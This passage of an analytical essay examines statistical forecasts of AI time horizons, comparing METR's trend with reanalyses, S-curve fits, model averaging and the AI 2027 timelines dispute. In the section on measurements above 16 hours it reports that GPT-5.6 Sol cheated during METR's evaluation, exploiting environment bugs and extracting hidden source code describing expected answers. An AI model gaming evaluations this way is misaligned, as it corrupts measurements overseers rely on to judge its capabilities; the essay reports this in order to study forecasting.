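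The reanalysis also fitted a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The posterior for that date was practically the same as the prior, so the data contained almost no information about it.

### The exchange over 80% horizons

The reanalysis also claimed that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. The argument depends on how much tasks of equal length vary in difficulty. Suppose a system succeeds 80% of the time on a one-hour task of average difficulty, 98% of the time on an easier one and 25% of the time on a harder one. Its success rate on a task picked at random from the three is 68%. It would reach 80% on randomly chosen tasks only if they were shorter. The post calls the horizon for tasks of average difficulty "typical" and the horizon for randomly chosen tasks "marginal".

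METR staff replied in the comments that their method is closer to the marginal version. They fit one curve to all the tasks, including the unusually hard ones, so the spread in difficulty already makes the curve flatter and the 80% horizon shorter. For what they took to be Claude Opus 4.5, the post's typical horizon was about 110 minutes and its marginal horizon about 5 minutes, while METR's figure was 42 minutes. The author withdrew the claim that METR computes the typical version but was not convinced that METR's figure is a marginal horizon either.

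A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and obtained 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suggested that tasks without measured human times might explain the difference. METR's estimates for such tasks are rough, and he recalled hearing that on some tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three. The reanalysis treats every human time as exact, so errors in the estimates are counted as differences in difficulty, which lowers the marginal horizon. His own model calculates horizons only from tasks with measured times.

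The disagreement matters to someone deciding whether to rely on a system today. It affects the forecast dates less, because switching definitions lowers the whole trend without changing its slope much. With the linear curve, the switch moves the predicted date for an 80% horizon of 125 years from December 2032 to August 2034.

### A curve that levels off

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) argued that METR's data support a slowdown about as well as continued exponential growth. The paper fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading systems, the last of which was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025. The curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

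This comparison favours the S-curve because it measures errors in the horizons themselves instead of their logarithms. Predicting 8 minutes for a system with a horizon of 4 minutes adds only 16 to the total squared error, while a 20% miss at 160 minutes adds about 1,000. The early systems therefore have little effect on the total, although they supply most of the evidence for exponential growth. METR fitted its line to minimise errors in the logarithm, so the line was not optimised for this measure. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they measured every error on the data used in the fit.

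Later measurements do not fit this curve. An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. The leading systems around June 2025 had horizons of roughly 100 minutes, which implies a ceiling near 200 minutes. Even the bottom of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, is well above that. METR cautions that when only the rising part of an S-curve is visible, small changes in the data can move the fitted ceiling enormously.

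Ge and colleagues also offered a second model, which has a better claim to represent how progress happens. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the abilities a system gains from basic training and one for the later training that teaches it to reason step by step:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The estimated inflection points were November 2024 for basic training and June 2026 for reasoning. The paper proves that a product of several such curves with evenly spaced inflection points can look exponential until the last component levels off. According to the paper, METR's trend continues only if another breakthrough arrives in time.

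That would be useful knowledge about δ, like knowing that friction always reduces a machine's output. δ turns negative if no new technology appears. But the friction was certain to grow with effort, whereas nobody knows when the next breakthrough will come. Ge and colleagues leave that question to others and describe their model as a plausible alternative, not a rigorous forecast.

### A scale built from many benchmarks

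METR's trend depends on one suite of tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. The formula resembles the item-response one, but it predicts a system's average score on a whole benchmark:

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-curve from 0 to 1. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, so Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65.

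The capability of the leading models rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Extending this line from October 2025 to October 2028 gave a score of about 4.4. To make the number easier to interpret, they fitted a formula that converts capability into METR's time horizon:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C_m − 4.58)

The forecast for October 2028 came out at 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

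Uncertainty about the slope accounts for practically the whole width of that interval. Over three years, the difference between 0.45 and 0.67 units a year adds up to 0.66 units, which the formula converts into a factor of 11.4. The upper end of the interval, 30 weeks, is 11.5 times the lower end, 2.6 weeks. The interval therefore allows almost nothing for a change in the trend or for errors in the conversion, although the converted values explained only 85% of the variation in log horizons.

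Ho and colleagues checked for a change in the past trend by fitting a line that could bend once. The best-fitting break was in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. Both slopes lie outside the interval for the single line's slope. Continuing at 0.689 instead of 0.55 for three years would make the predicted horizon 4.7 times as long.

The break is uncertain. The increase was 1.95-fold, just below the twofold threshold Ho and colleagues had set for detecting an acceleration. In simulated data with no acceleration, their procedure detected one 38% of the time on average. However, METR's horizons, which they did not use to build their scale, also appear to have grown faster from about 2024, and this gives the break some support.

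### Averaging over shapes

An analyst who cannot choose between several curves can average their forecasts, a method called Bayesian model averaging:

p(q | data) = Σ p(q | curve k, data) × p(curve k | data)

Each curve gives a prediction of the quantity of interest q, and the analyst weights each prediction by the curve's posterior probability. The LessWrong reanalysis does this informally by giving the quadratic and the power law equal weight, which produces a mean date of about April 2031 for a marginal 80% horizon of 125 years.

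Model averaging works as a discrete inadequacy term. If the linear curve is the simulator, the inadequacy term δ(t) is the difference between the true curve and the line. Kennedy and O'Hagan's Gaussian process spreads the prior for δ over infinitely many functions, whereas model averaging puts all the probability on a few families, such as no departure, a quadratic departure and a departure that levels off.

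Averaging the curves makes the uncertainty more realistic when they disagree. With the linear curve alone, the forecast date for a 50% horizon of 125 years has a standard deviation of about 0.6 years. If the linear, quadratic and power-law curves get equal weight, the mean date is around the end of 2030 and the standard deviation is about 1.4 years, with more than half of the variance coming from disagreement between the curves. Giving the saturating curve a quarter of the weight would change the forecast more, because there would be about a 25% chance that the horizon never reaches 125 years.

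The weights pose the same difficulty as the prior on δ did for the simple machine. If the data hardly distinguish the curves, the posterior weights stay close to the prior weights, and collecting more results on existing systems will not change them much. Averaging also gives no probability to shapes the analyst left out. For example, none of the four curves allows a sudden change of speed, even though the reanalysis describes the bend around 2024 as well known.

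### Which forecasts include an inadequacy term

None of these forecasts includes an explicit term δ(t) for an unknown departure from the trend, with its own distribution over time. They handle the possibility of such a departure in different ways.

| Forecast | Trend | Allowance for departures from it |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Exponential | None. The intervals reflect the sample of tasks and runs |
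| LessWrong reanalysis | Four curves | A choice of curves, and an independent deviation for each system |
| Ge and colleagues | S-curve, or a product of two | None within either model |
| Ho and colleagues | Straight line in capability | None. They tested for a past break but did not include future ones |
| Cotra | Exponential | An interval widened by judgement |

The reanalysis comes closest. It includes a deviation for each system because two systems released on the same day can differ in ability. But these deviations are independent, so one system's deviation gives no information about the next system's, whereas a real acceleration would push a whole series of later systems above the line.

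Cotra included δ in her forecast without writing it down. In January 2026, she extended METR's long-run trend and got slightly less than 20 hours for the end of the year. Because the recent trend might be faster, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. If her uncertainty is a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, those percentiles correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.84 doublings after one year. That spread has to cover measurement error and uncertainty about the slope as well as any departure from the trend.

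### Three priors for the departure from trend

A formal δ(t) would require deciding how departures develop over time. Three invented priors, all with a mean of zero, show how much the forecast depends on this choice.

In the first, δ is stationary, with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings and a correlation length of a few months. Progress may run ahead of the line for a while, but it always returns to it. Kennedy and O'Hagan's usual prior behaves this way far from the data.

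In the second, the level of δ follows a random walk whose standard deviation after t years is √t doublings. A breakthrough raises all later horizons by the same factor, and growth then continues at its previous rate.

The third prior applies a random walk to the slope, so the number of doublings per year drifts, with a standard deviation of 1 after one year. Each change in slope affects every later year, so the effects accumulate, and the standard deviation of δ after t years is t^1.5/√3.

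The table converts these into 95% bands. A factor of 2 means that the horizon could be twice or half the central forecast.

| Time ahead | Stationary | Random walk in level | Random walk in slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 1 year | 2.0 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| 2 years | 2.0 | 6.8 | 9.2 |
| 4 years | 2.0 | 15 | 530 |

Of the three priors, the random walk in slope gives the narrowest band after six months and by far the widest after four years. A forecaster could check her intervals against new systems every six months and still not know which prior is right for 2030.

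The central forecast starts at 12 hours, doubles every 131 days and reaches about 27,000 hours after four years, or 14 working years of 2,000 hours. With the stationary prior, the band runs from 7 to 27 working years. With the random walk in level, it runs from just under one year to about 200. With the random walk in slope, it runs from 51 hours, about four times the starting horizon, to more than 7,000 working years.

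These bands leave out uncertainty about the line itself. METR's interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time makes the forecast uncertain by a factor of about 5 in either direction after four years. Adding the stationary δ raises this factor only to about 5.6, so an analyst could include a formal inadequacy term and barely widen her forecast.

The history of the trend counts against the stationary prior. If the break that Ho and colleagues found is real, their conversion formula implies that growth rose by about 1.8 doublings a year in 2024, a change that would typically take the random walk in slope about three years. Growth may have changed again since. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95%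 interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That estimate covers only one developer, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions.

The trend may have changed speed twice, which is very little data for estimating how much its slope drifts. Halving the assumed drift over one year, from 1 to 0.5 doublings per year, would shrink the four-year band from a factor of 530 to a factor of 23.

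## What the inadequacy term cannot represent about future AI

A forecaster who adds δ(t) to a trend in time horizons can allow for temporary departures from the line and for uncertainty that grows with the length of the forecast. She can also average over competing curves and add a term for measurement errors that all the systems share.

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis indicates that counting the attempts in which people failed a task would raise the measured horizons by 28 to 47%, or about half a doubling, and that uncertainty about the human times would widen each horizon's interval by 14%. These errors are small enough for the method to handle.

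The inadequacy term helps much less if a forecaster wants to predict something other than the horizon, if the measurement stops working, or if progress begins to have new causes.

### Predicting research and economic effects

Few people care about time horizons for their own sake. A government may want to know when AI will do most AI research without human help, or how much it will add to economic output. Nobody can use horizon data alone to estimate the error in a forecast of automated research, just as the engineer could not use her spring's stretch alone to correct her prediction of its period.

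METR (2026) explained why it is difficult to convert a time horizon into a research speed-up. Doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because even if an AI system needs half as many human interventions, each one will probably take more work as the system fails in more complex ways. To make the conversion, METR would need detailed records of the time people spend writing prompts, waiting and checking results. Its tasks are also self-contained, whereas most projects that last months require collaboration, so it is unclear whether a system with a three-year horizon could do an employee's job alone or would need a manager's feedback.

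Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR found that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. If that ratio stayed constant, it would only delay the forecast, by 1.9 to 2.4 years at a doubling time of 131 days. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, which gives a forecaster some reason to keep the software trend and delay it by a fixed amount.

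But the gap may be growing. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, and concludes that the systems handle much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmark trends suggest. OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Four months is a short period, and staff may hand over harder tasks as the systems improve, which would hide some of the progress. However, AI systems also did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

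Researchers can avoid the conversion by measuring the target directly. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to The Indian Express, employees who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Yet METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before, so a forecaster who knew only the productivity figure would have badly misjudged the rate of improvement. Employees may overestimate their own productivity, or faster individual work may add less to overall progress than it seems to.

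Direct measurements are still scarce. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from this one had several plausible interpretations, even for the researchers who saw it.

### Measurements above 16 hours

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the Time Horizon 1.1 task suite. METR lists 31 of the suite's 228 tasks as taking a person at least eight hours, and The Decoder reports that only five take 16 hours or more. If a system's true success rate on tasks that long were 50%, its score on five of them would have a standard error of about 22 percentage points.

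A Bayesian analysis can still use a reading such as "at least 16 hours". The likelihood is the probability that the measurement exceeds 16 hours. But the reading fits a true horizon of 100 hours about as well as one of 2,000, because both are well above that limit. Their relative probability therefore depends almost entirely on the prior.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused a more serious problem, because its estimated horizon depended on how METR (2026) treated the attempts in which it cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy. In the June evaluation, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

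| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The first and last estimates differ by at least 4.6 doublings, or about 20 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. The interval for the middle estimate spans almost ten doublings. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust.

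These estimates disagree because they define success differently, not by chance, so increasing the noise ε would not represent the disagreement properly. A forecaster can at least use one definition throughout, such as METR's standard practice of counting cheating as failure. But if newer systems cheat more, some of their recorded failures will be on tasks they could have solved honestly. The measured trend would then flatten even if their abilities kept growing at the same rate, and the fit would show a slowdown in ability that had not happened.

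METR nevertheless judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing systems. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was reasonable for a safety assessment, but a forecaster cannot use that judgement to test the trend, because METR used the trend to reach it.

Less dramatic choices also affect the results, and METR (2026) noted in March that this sensitivity was growing as systems approached the limit of the suite. The mistake it had just corrected lowered recent horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less, so the correction also changed the slope. Errors in the human times may also have inflated the leading systems' horizons. METR mentions one approach in which removing this effect lowers them by about 30%, but it cannot rule out any reduction from zero to 60% (1.3 doublings).

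Longer tasks can raise the ceiling, and METR added some in November. But Kinniment and colleagues say the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

### AI that speeds up AI research

For most of the period METR's trend covers, people did nearly all the work of improving AI. That appears to be changing at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration in the company's progress, but considers this very uncertain. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

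The forecasting equation makes δ a function of the date alone. But if AI speeds up its own development, the growth rate also depends on how capable the systems already are. A stationary prior is particularly unsuitable because it pulls predicted progress back towards the line, even though feedback would move actual progress further from it.

The random walk in slope does better because it allows a faster pace to continue. If time horizons accelerated by a factor of 1.9, like the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models, growth would increase from 2.8 to 5.3 doublings a year. Under the earlier prior, the slope's drift after a year has a standard deviation of one doubling per year, so a change that large in either direction has a probability of only about 1%.

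But the 1.9 is uncertain. Bot Mutiny reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analysis choices and is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. At 1.4, the change is only 1.1 standard deviations, which is unsurprising. A forecaster therefore cannot yet tell whether her prior has failed.

Developers also do not release some of their strongest systems. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no lasting change of pace. thezvi reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. A forecaster who fits only released systems may miss an acceleration for months.

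She could write the feedback into the simulator, with a parameter for how strongly AI's current ability affects the pace of research. This would be a form of embedded inadequacy, and it would give the departure from trend a direction as well as a size. But she would have to estimate the parameter from about a year of data, much of it confidential.

### Shortages and deliberate slowdowns

Progress could also slow down if chips, electricity or money become scarce, which would make δ negative. A forecaster who knows roughly when this will happen can include it in her prior, but she cannot get the date from the trend, because the fitted period contains no comparable shortage.

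A pause in development is easy to represent once it has happened. If all developers stopped for six months and then resumed at the old pace, every later horizon would be 1.4 doublings (a factor of 2.6) shorter than without the pause. The random walk in level allows for changes of this size, but its probabilities are not based on any knowledge of whether developers will agree to stop.

The Indian Express reports that in 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown after several hacking incidents involving AI agents. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed.

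The forecast can influence that decision. *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi's survey of reactions to METR's Anthropic report, describes many people as reconsidering their timelines and the AI researcher Paul Christiano as calling for a pause. If people believe an alarming forecast and pause AI development, their response may make the forecast wrong. Nuclear physicists do not have this problem, since publishing a predicted mass does not change the nucleus.

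One solution is to forecast what will happen if nobody deliberately slows AI development, and to estimate the probability of a slowdown separately. The forecast can use the trend, but estimating that probability takes political judgement, and past time horizons are almost no help with it.

### Abilities that do not have a trend yet

δ(t) is the whole difference between reality and the trend, so in one sense it already includes unknown causes. But the forecaster estimates its size from years when those causes had no effect. She can widen the prior to allow for them, though she cannot estimate from the data how much to widen it. If nobody has measured an ability, she has no trend to which she can add δ(t).

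In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) argues that this makes extrapolation underestimate AI. He accepts that extrapolation often works better for tasks that AI can already do with some competence, but he thinks it misleads for other tasks. His example is a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do. It omits programming, mathematics and answering questions, all of which had become central by 2025.

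Erdil makes the same objection to the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu starts with the 20% of tasks that language models could affect and assumes that automating 23% of those would be worthwhile, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. Cutting the cost of each by about 15% raises productivity on those tasks by 17.6%, so the total gain is about 0.8% by Erdil's arithmetic.

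Ordinary uncertainty about the inputs would not change the estimate much. Raising all three by half gives a gain of about 3%. Putting intervals around the inputs does not address Erdil's objection that future systems will do tasks outside the original 20%, and that the estimate therefore describes a better version of existing technology.

As an alternative, Erdil reasons from the human brain, which shows that a system with limited computing power can do everything people do. Developers already have enough computing power to match estimates of what a brain uses over 30 years. He thinks they lack a good enough learning algorithm. Evolution found one using at most about 10⁴⁵ operations. Erdil assumes that the number of operations developers need to find one is equally likely to fall in any tenfold range between what they have already used, perhaps 10³⁰, and that upper limit.

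If total spending on computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, developers will cover three of the 15 tenfold steps, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, but then argues that the true probability is significantly higher, because developers can compensate for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

The result depends heavily on the upper limit. With a limit of 10³⁵ instead of 10⁴⁵, the same calculation would give 60% before halving. Erdil's approach therefore still needs a prior, and no past measurements test the one he chose. Its advantage is that it gives some probability to abilities that have no track record.

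### From computing power to task success

Extrapolation in physics can work when a trusted theory connects well-tested components and each component stays within its tested range. The closest equivalent in AI is a chain in which computing power determines a model's loss and the loss determines how well the model performs tasks.

The first link is the stronger one. Scaling laws have predicted the loss of held-out networks that used far more compute than the networks the laws were fitted to. But a scaling law is a fitted curve, so it is one of the components and cannot also serve as the trusted theory. Some constraints hold at every scale (a success rate cannot exceed 100%, for example), but they do little to narrow down what next year's model will be able to do.

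A scaling law's inputs, such as the number of weights and the amount of training data, also leave the tested range whenever developers build a neural network larger than those tested. The forecaster must therefore extrapolate the scaling law as well as the whole system, whereas a longer bridge can put stresses on its joints that engineers have already tested.

The second link failed a recent test. OpenAI has published the loss of its models after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, though they were released almost three years apart. Even at METR's slowest doubling time, 196 days, time horizons would have doubled about five times in that period. A forecaster who had known GPT-5.2's pretraining loss in advance would have expected almost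 no improvement. Thezvi attributes most of the progress to later stages of training and the shift to models that reason step by step.

The published losses may not be exactly comparable, because newer models divide text into different units. Toby Ord, a researcher who has written about AI scaling, worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI concedes that it used little held-out text. Pretraining loss has begun to improve again since GPT-5.3, so the link may become more useful. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

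A forecaster could add a component for the later training, but she would need a law for how reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, improves performance on different kinds of tasks. According to Newsroom America, this training has produced gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply to tasks where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Choosing a research direction is one such task, so the law would probably be weakest for the judgement that automated research requires.

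### The dispute over AI 2027's curve

Neither theory nor data settles how time horizons will grow, so forecasters have to choose a prior on the shape of the curve. That choice led to a public dispute after the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, in April 2025. The scenario came with a model that forecast when a company would develop a superhuman coder, a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

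The simpler version of the model extended METR's trend. It gave 45% of the probability to growth faster than exponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T and each later one takes d times as long as its predecessor, the time for n doublings is

T(1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

With d = 0.9, this never exceeds 10T, however many doublings there are. The curve therefore reaches an infinite horizon on a definite date.

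In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of the model. Titotal noted that lowering the starting horizon from minutes to nanoseconds would not change the date when the curve becomes infinite. The model also fitted the past poorly when run backwards, and titotal considered the arguments for its shape weak. Two curves with three parameters each could fit METR's data almost equally well, yet one became infinite by 2030 while the other reached a time horizon of only a few months.

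*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that correcting a bug titotal had found moved the median date for a superhuman coder by about nine months. With all the corrections, including those prompted by another critic, one forecaster's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The forecasters also agreed that many different curves fit the data.

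They defended faster-than-exponential growth in the time horizon on conceptual grounds. The horizon measures tasks by how long people take, so an AI system that outperformed people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. No exponential curve reaches infinity in finite time, so growth must eventually become faster than exponential if such a system is ever built. They also argued that very long tasks depend more on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, which are useful across many tasks. Doubling a horizon of 1,000 years should therefore take less progress than doubling one of a minute. They now think they should have given such growth a probability above 45%.

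This kind of knowledge helped with the machine's friction because it gives the likely direction of the model's error. But the friction prior required losses to be growing at particular efforts near the data. The argument from infinite horizons does not establish when growth must start to exceed the exponential, which could be next year or after another ten doublings. The argument about general skills gives reason to expect a gradual change, but no value for d.

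In a January 2026 note, METR accepts that there is a good argument for eventual faster-than-exponential growth, and adds that changing this one parameter can move the date in the AI Futures Project's model from 2028 to 2050. The following table shows the effect in a simpler calculation, which starts at 12 hours, takes 131 days for the first doubling, and counts a working year as 2,000 hours.

| d | Years to a horizon of one working year | Years to 125 working years | Years to an infinite horizon |
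|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 3.1 | 7.3 | Never |
| 1 | 2.6 | 5.1 | Never |
| 0.95 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 7.2 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

New measurements would be slow to distinguish d = 1 from d = 0.9. After four doublings, the two curves are only 74 days apart, and an uncertainty of half a doubling in one system's horizon, as for Claude Opus 4.5, is equivalent to about 65 days. The horizon after four doublings would also be 192 hours, far above the 16 hours that Time Horizon 1.1 can measure reliably.

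Titotal and the forecasters also disagree about whether anyone should act on such models. Titotal advises against basing life decisions on a model without strong conceptual or empirical support, and recommends plans that can withstand extreme uncertainty. The forecasters reply that people cannot avoid relying on some view of the future. Someone who decides to go to law school, for example, is implicitly betting that AI will not soon make the degree much less valuable.

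An explicit model can be better than an unstated guess because critics can find its mistakes, as titotal did. But this model is mainly useful for showing what follows from a chosen value of d, and its median date is not evidence that the value is correct.

### How dated forecasts turned out

Some shorter-term forecasts can already be checked. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled seeing reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached only about two hours and 17 minutes. Greenblatt had considered such fast progress possible but did not present it as his central forecast.

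Comments in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) compare *AI 2027*'s predictions with actual results. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, by the end of August. The best score by then was about 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario appeared, so only about half the predicted improvement occurred. A graph published with the scenario showed an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. METR put Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, at 42 minutes.

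The graph is a poor test of the underlying model because its curve was a rough illustration, not the model's output. But on each of these measures, progress in 2025 was slower than in the scenario or the fast case.

Forecasts for 2026 instead underestimated progress. Thezvi reports that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress that year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, whereas METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3, so the forecast may have been less wrong than it looks. Cotra, who had forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, soon decided that she had underestimated AI.

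| Quantity | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, August 2025 | 8 hours, in a fast case | 2.3 hours |
| SWE-bench score, August 2025 | 85% | About 75% |
| 80% horizon, end of 2025 | 4 hours | 42 minutes |
| Speed-up of AI progress, 2026 | 1.15 to 1.3 times | About 2 times, at one developer |

*AI 2027* predicted faster progress on the benchmark measures than occurred, but thezvi judges that the speed-up METR found at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario. Using the benchmark results to correct the scenario's forecast of research acceleration would therefore have moved that forecast in the wrong direction.

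These cases give almost no information about coverage. Most are single values without intervals, and people may have chosen to check them because they were striking. They are also not independent, because one slow year could explain all three misses in 2025. That leaves perhaps two independent cases. Intervals that cover half of all outcomes would contain both 25% of the time.

The forecasts also looked ahead by no more than about a year. METR's original 2025 extrapolation, one of the few longer forecasts, put the horizon at one working month (167 hours) in 2030. If the horizon doubled every 131 days from 12 hours in February 2026, it would reach 167 hours in mid-2027, about three years early.
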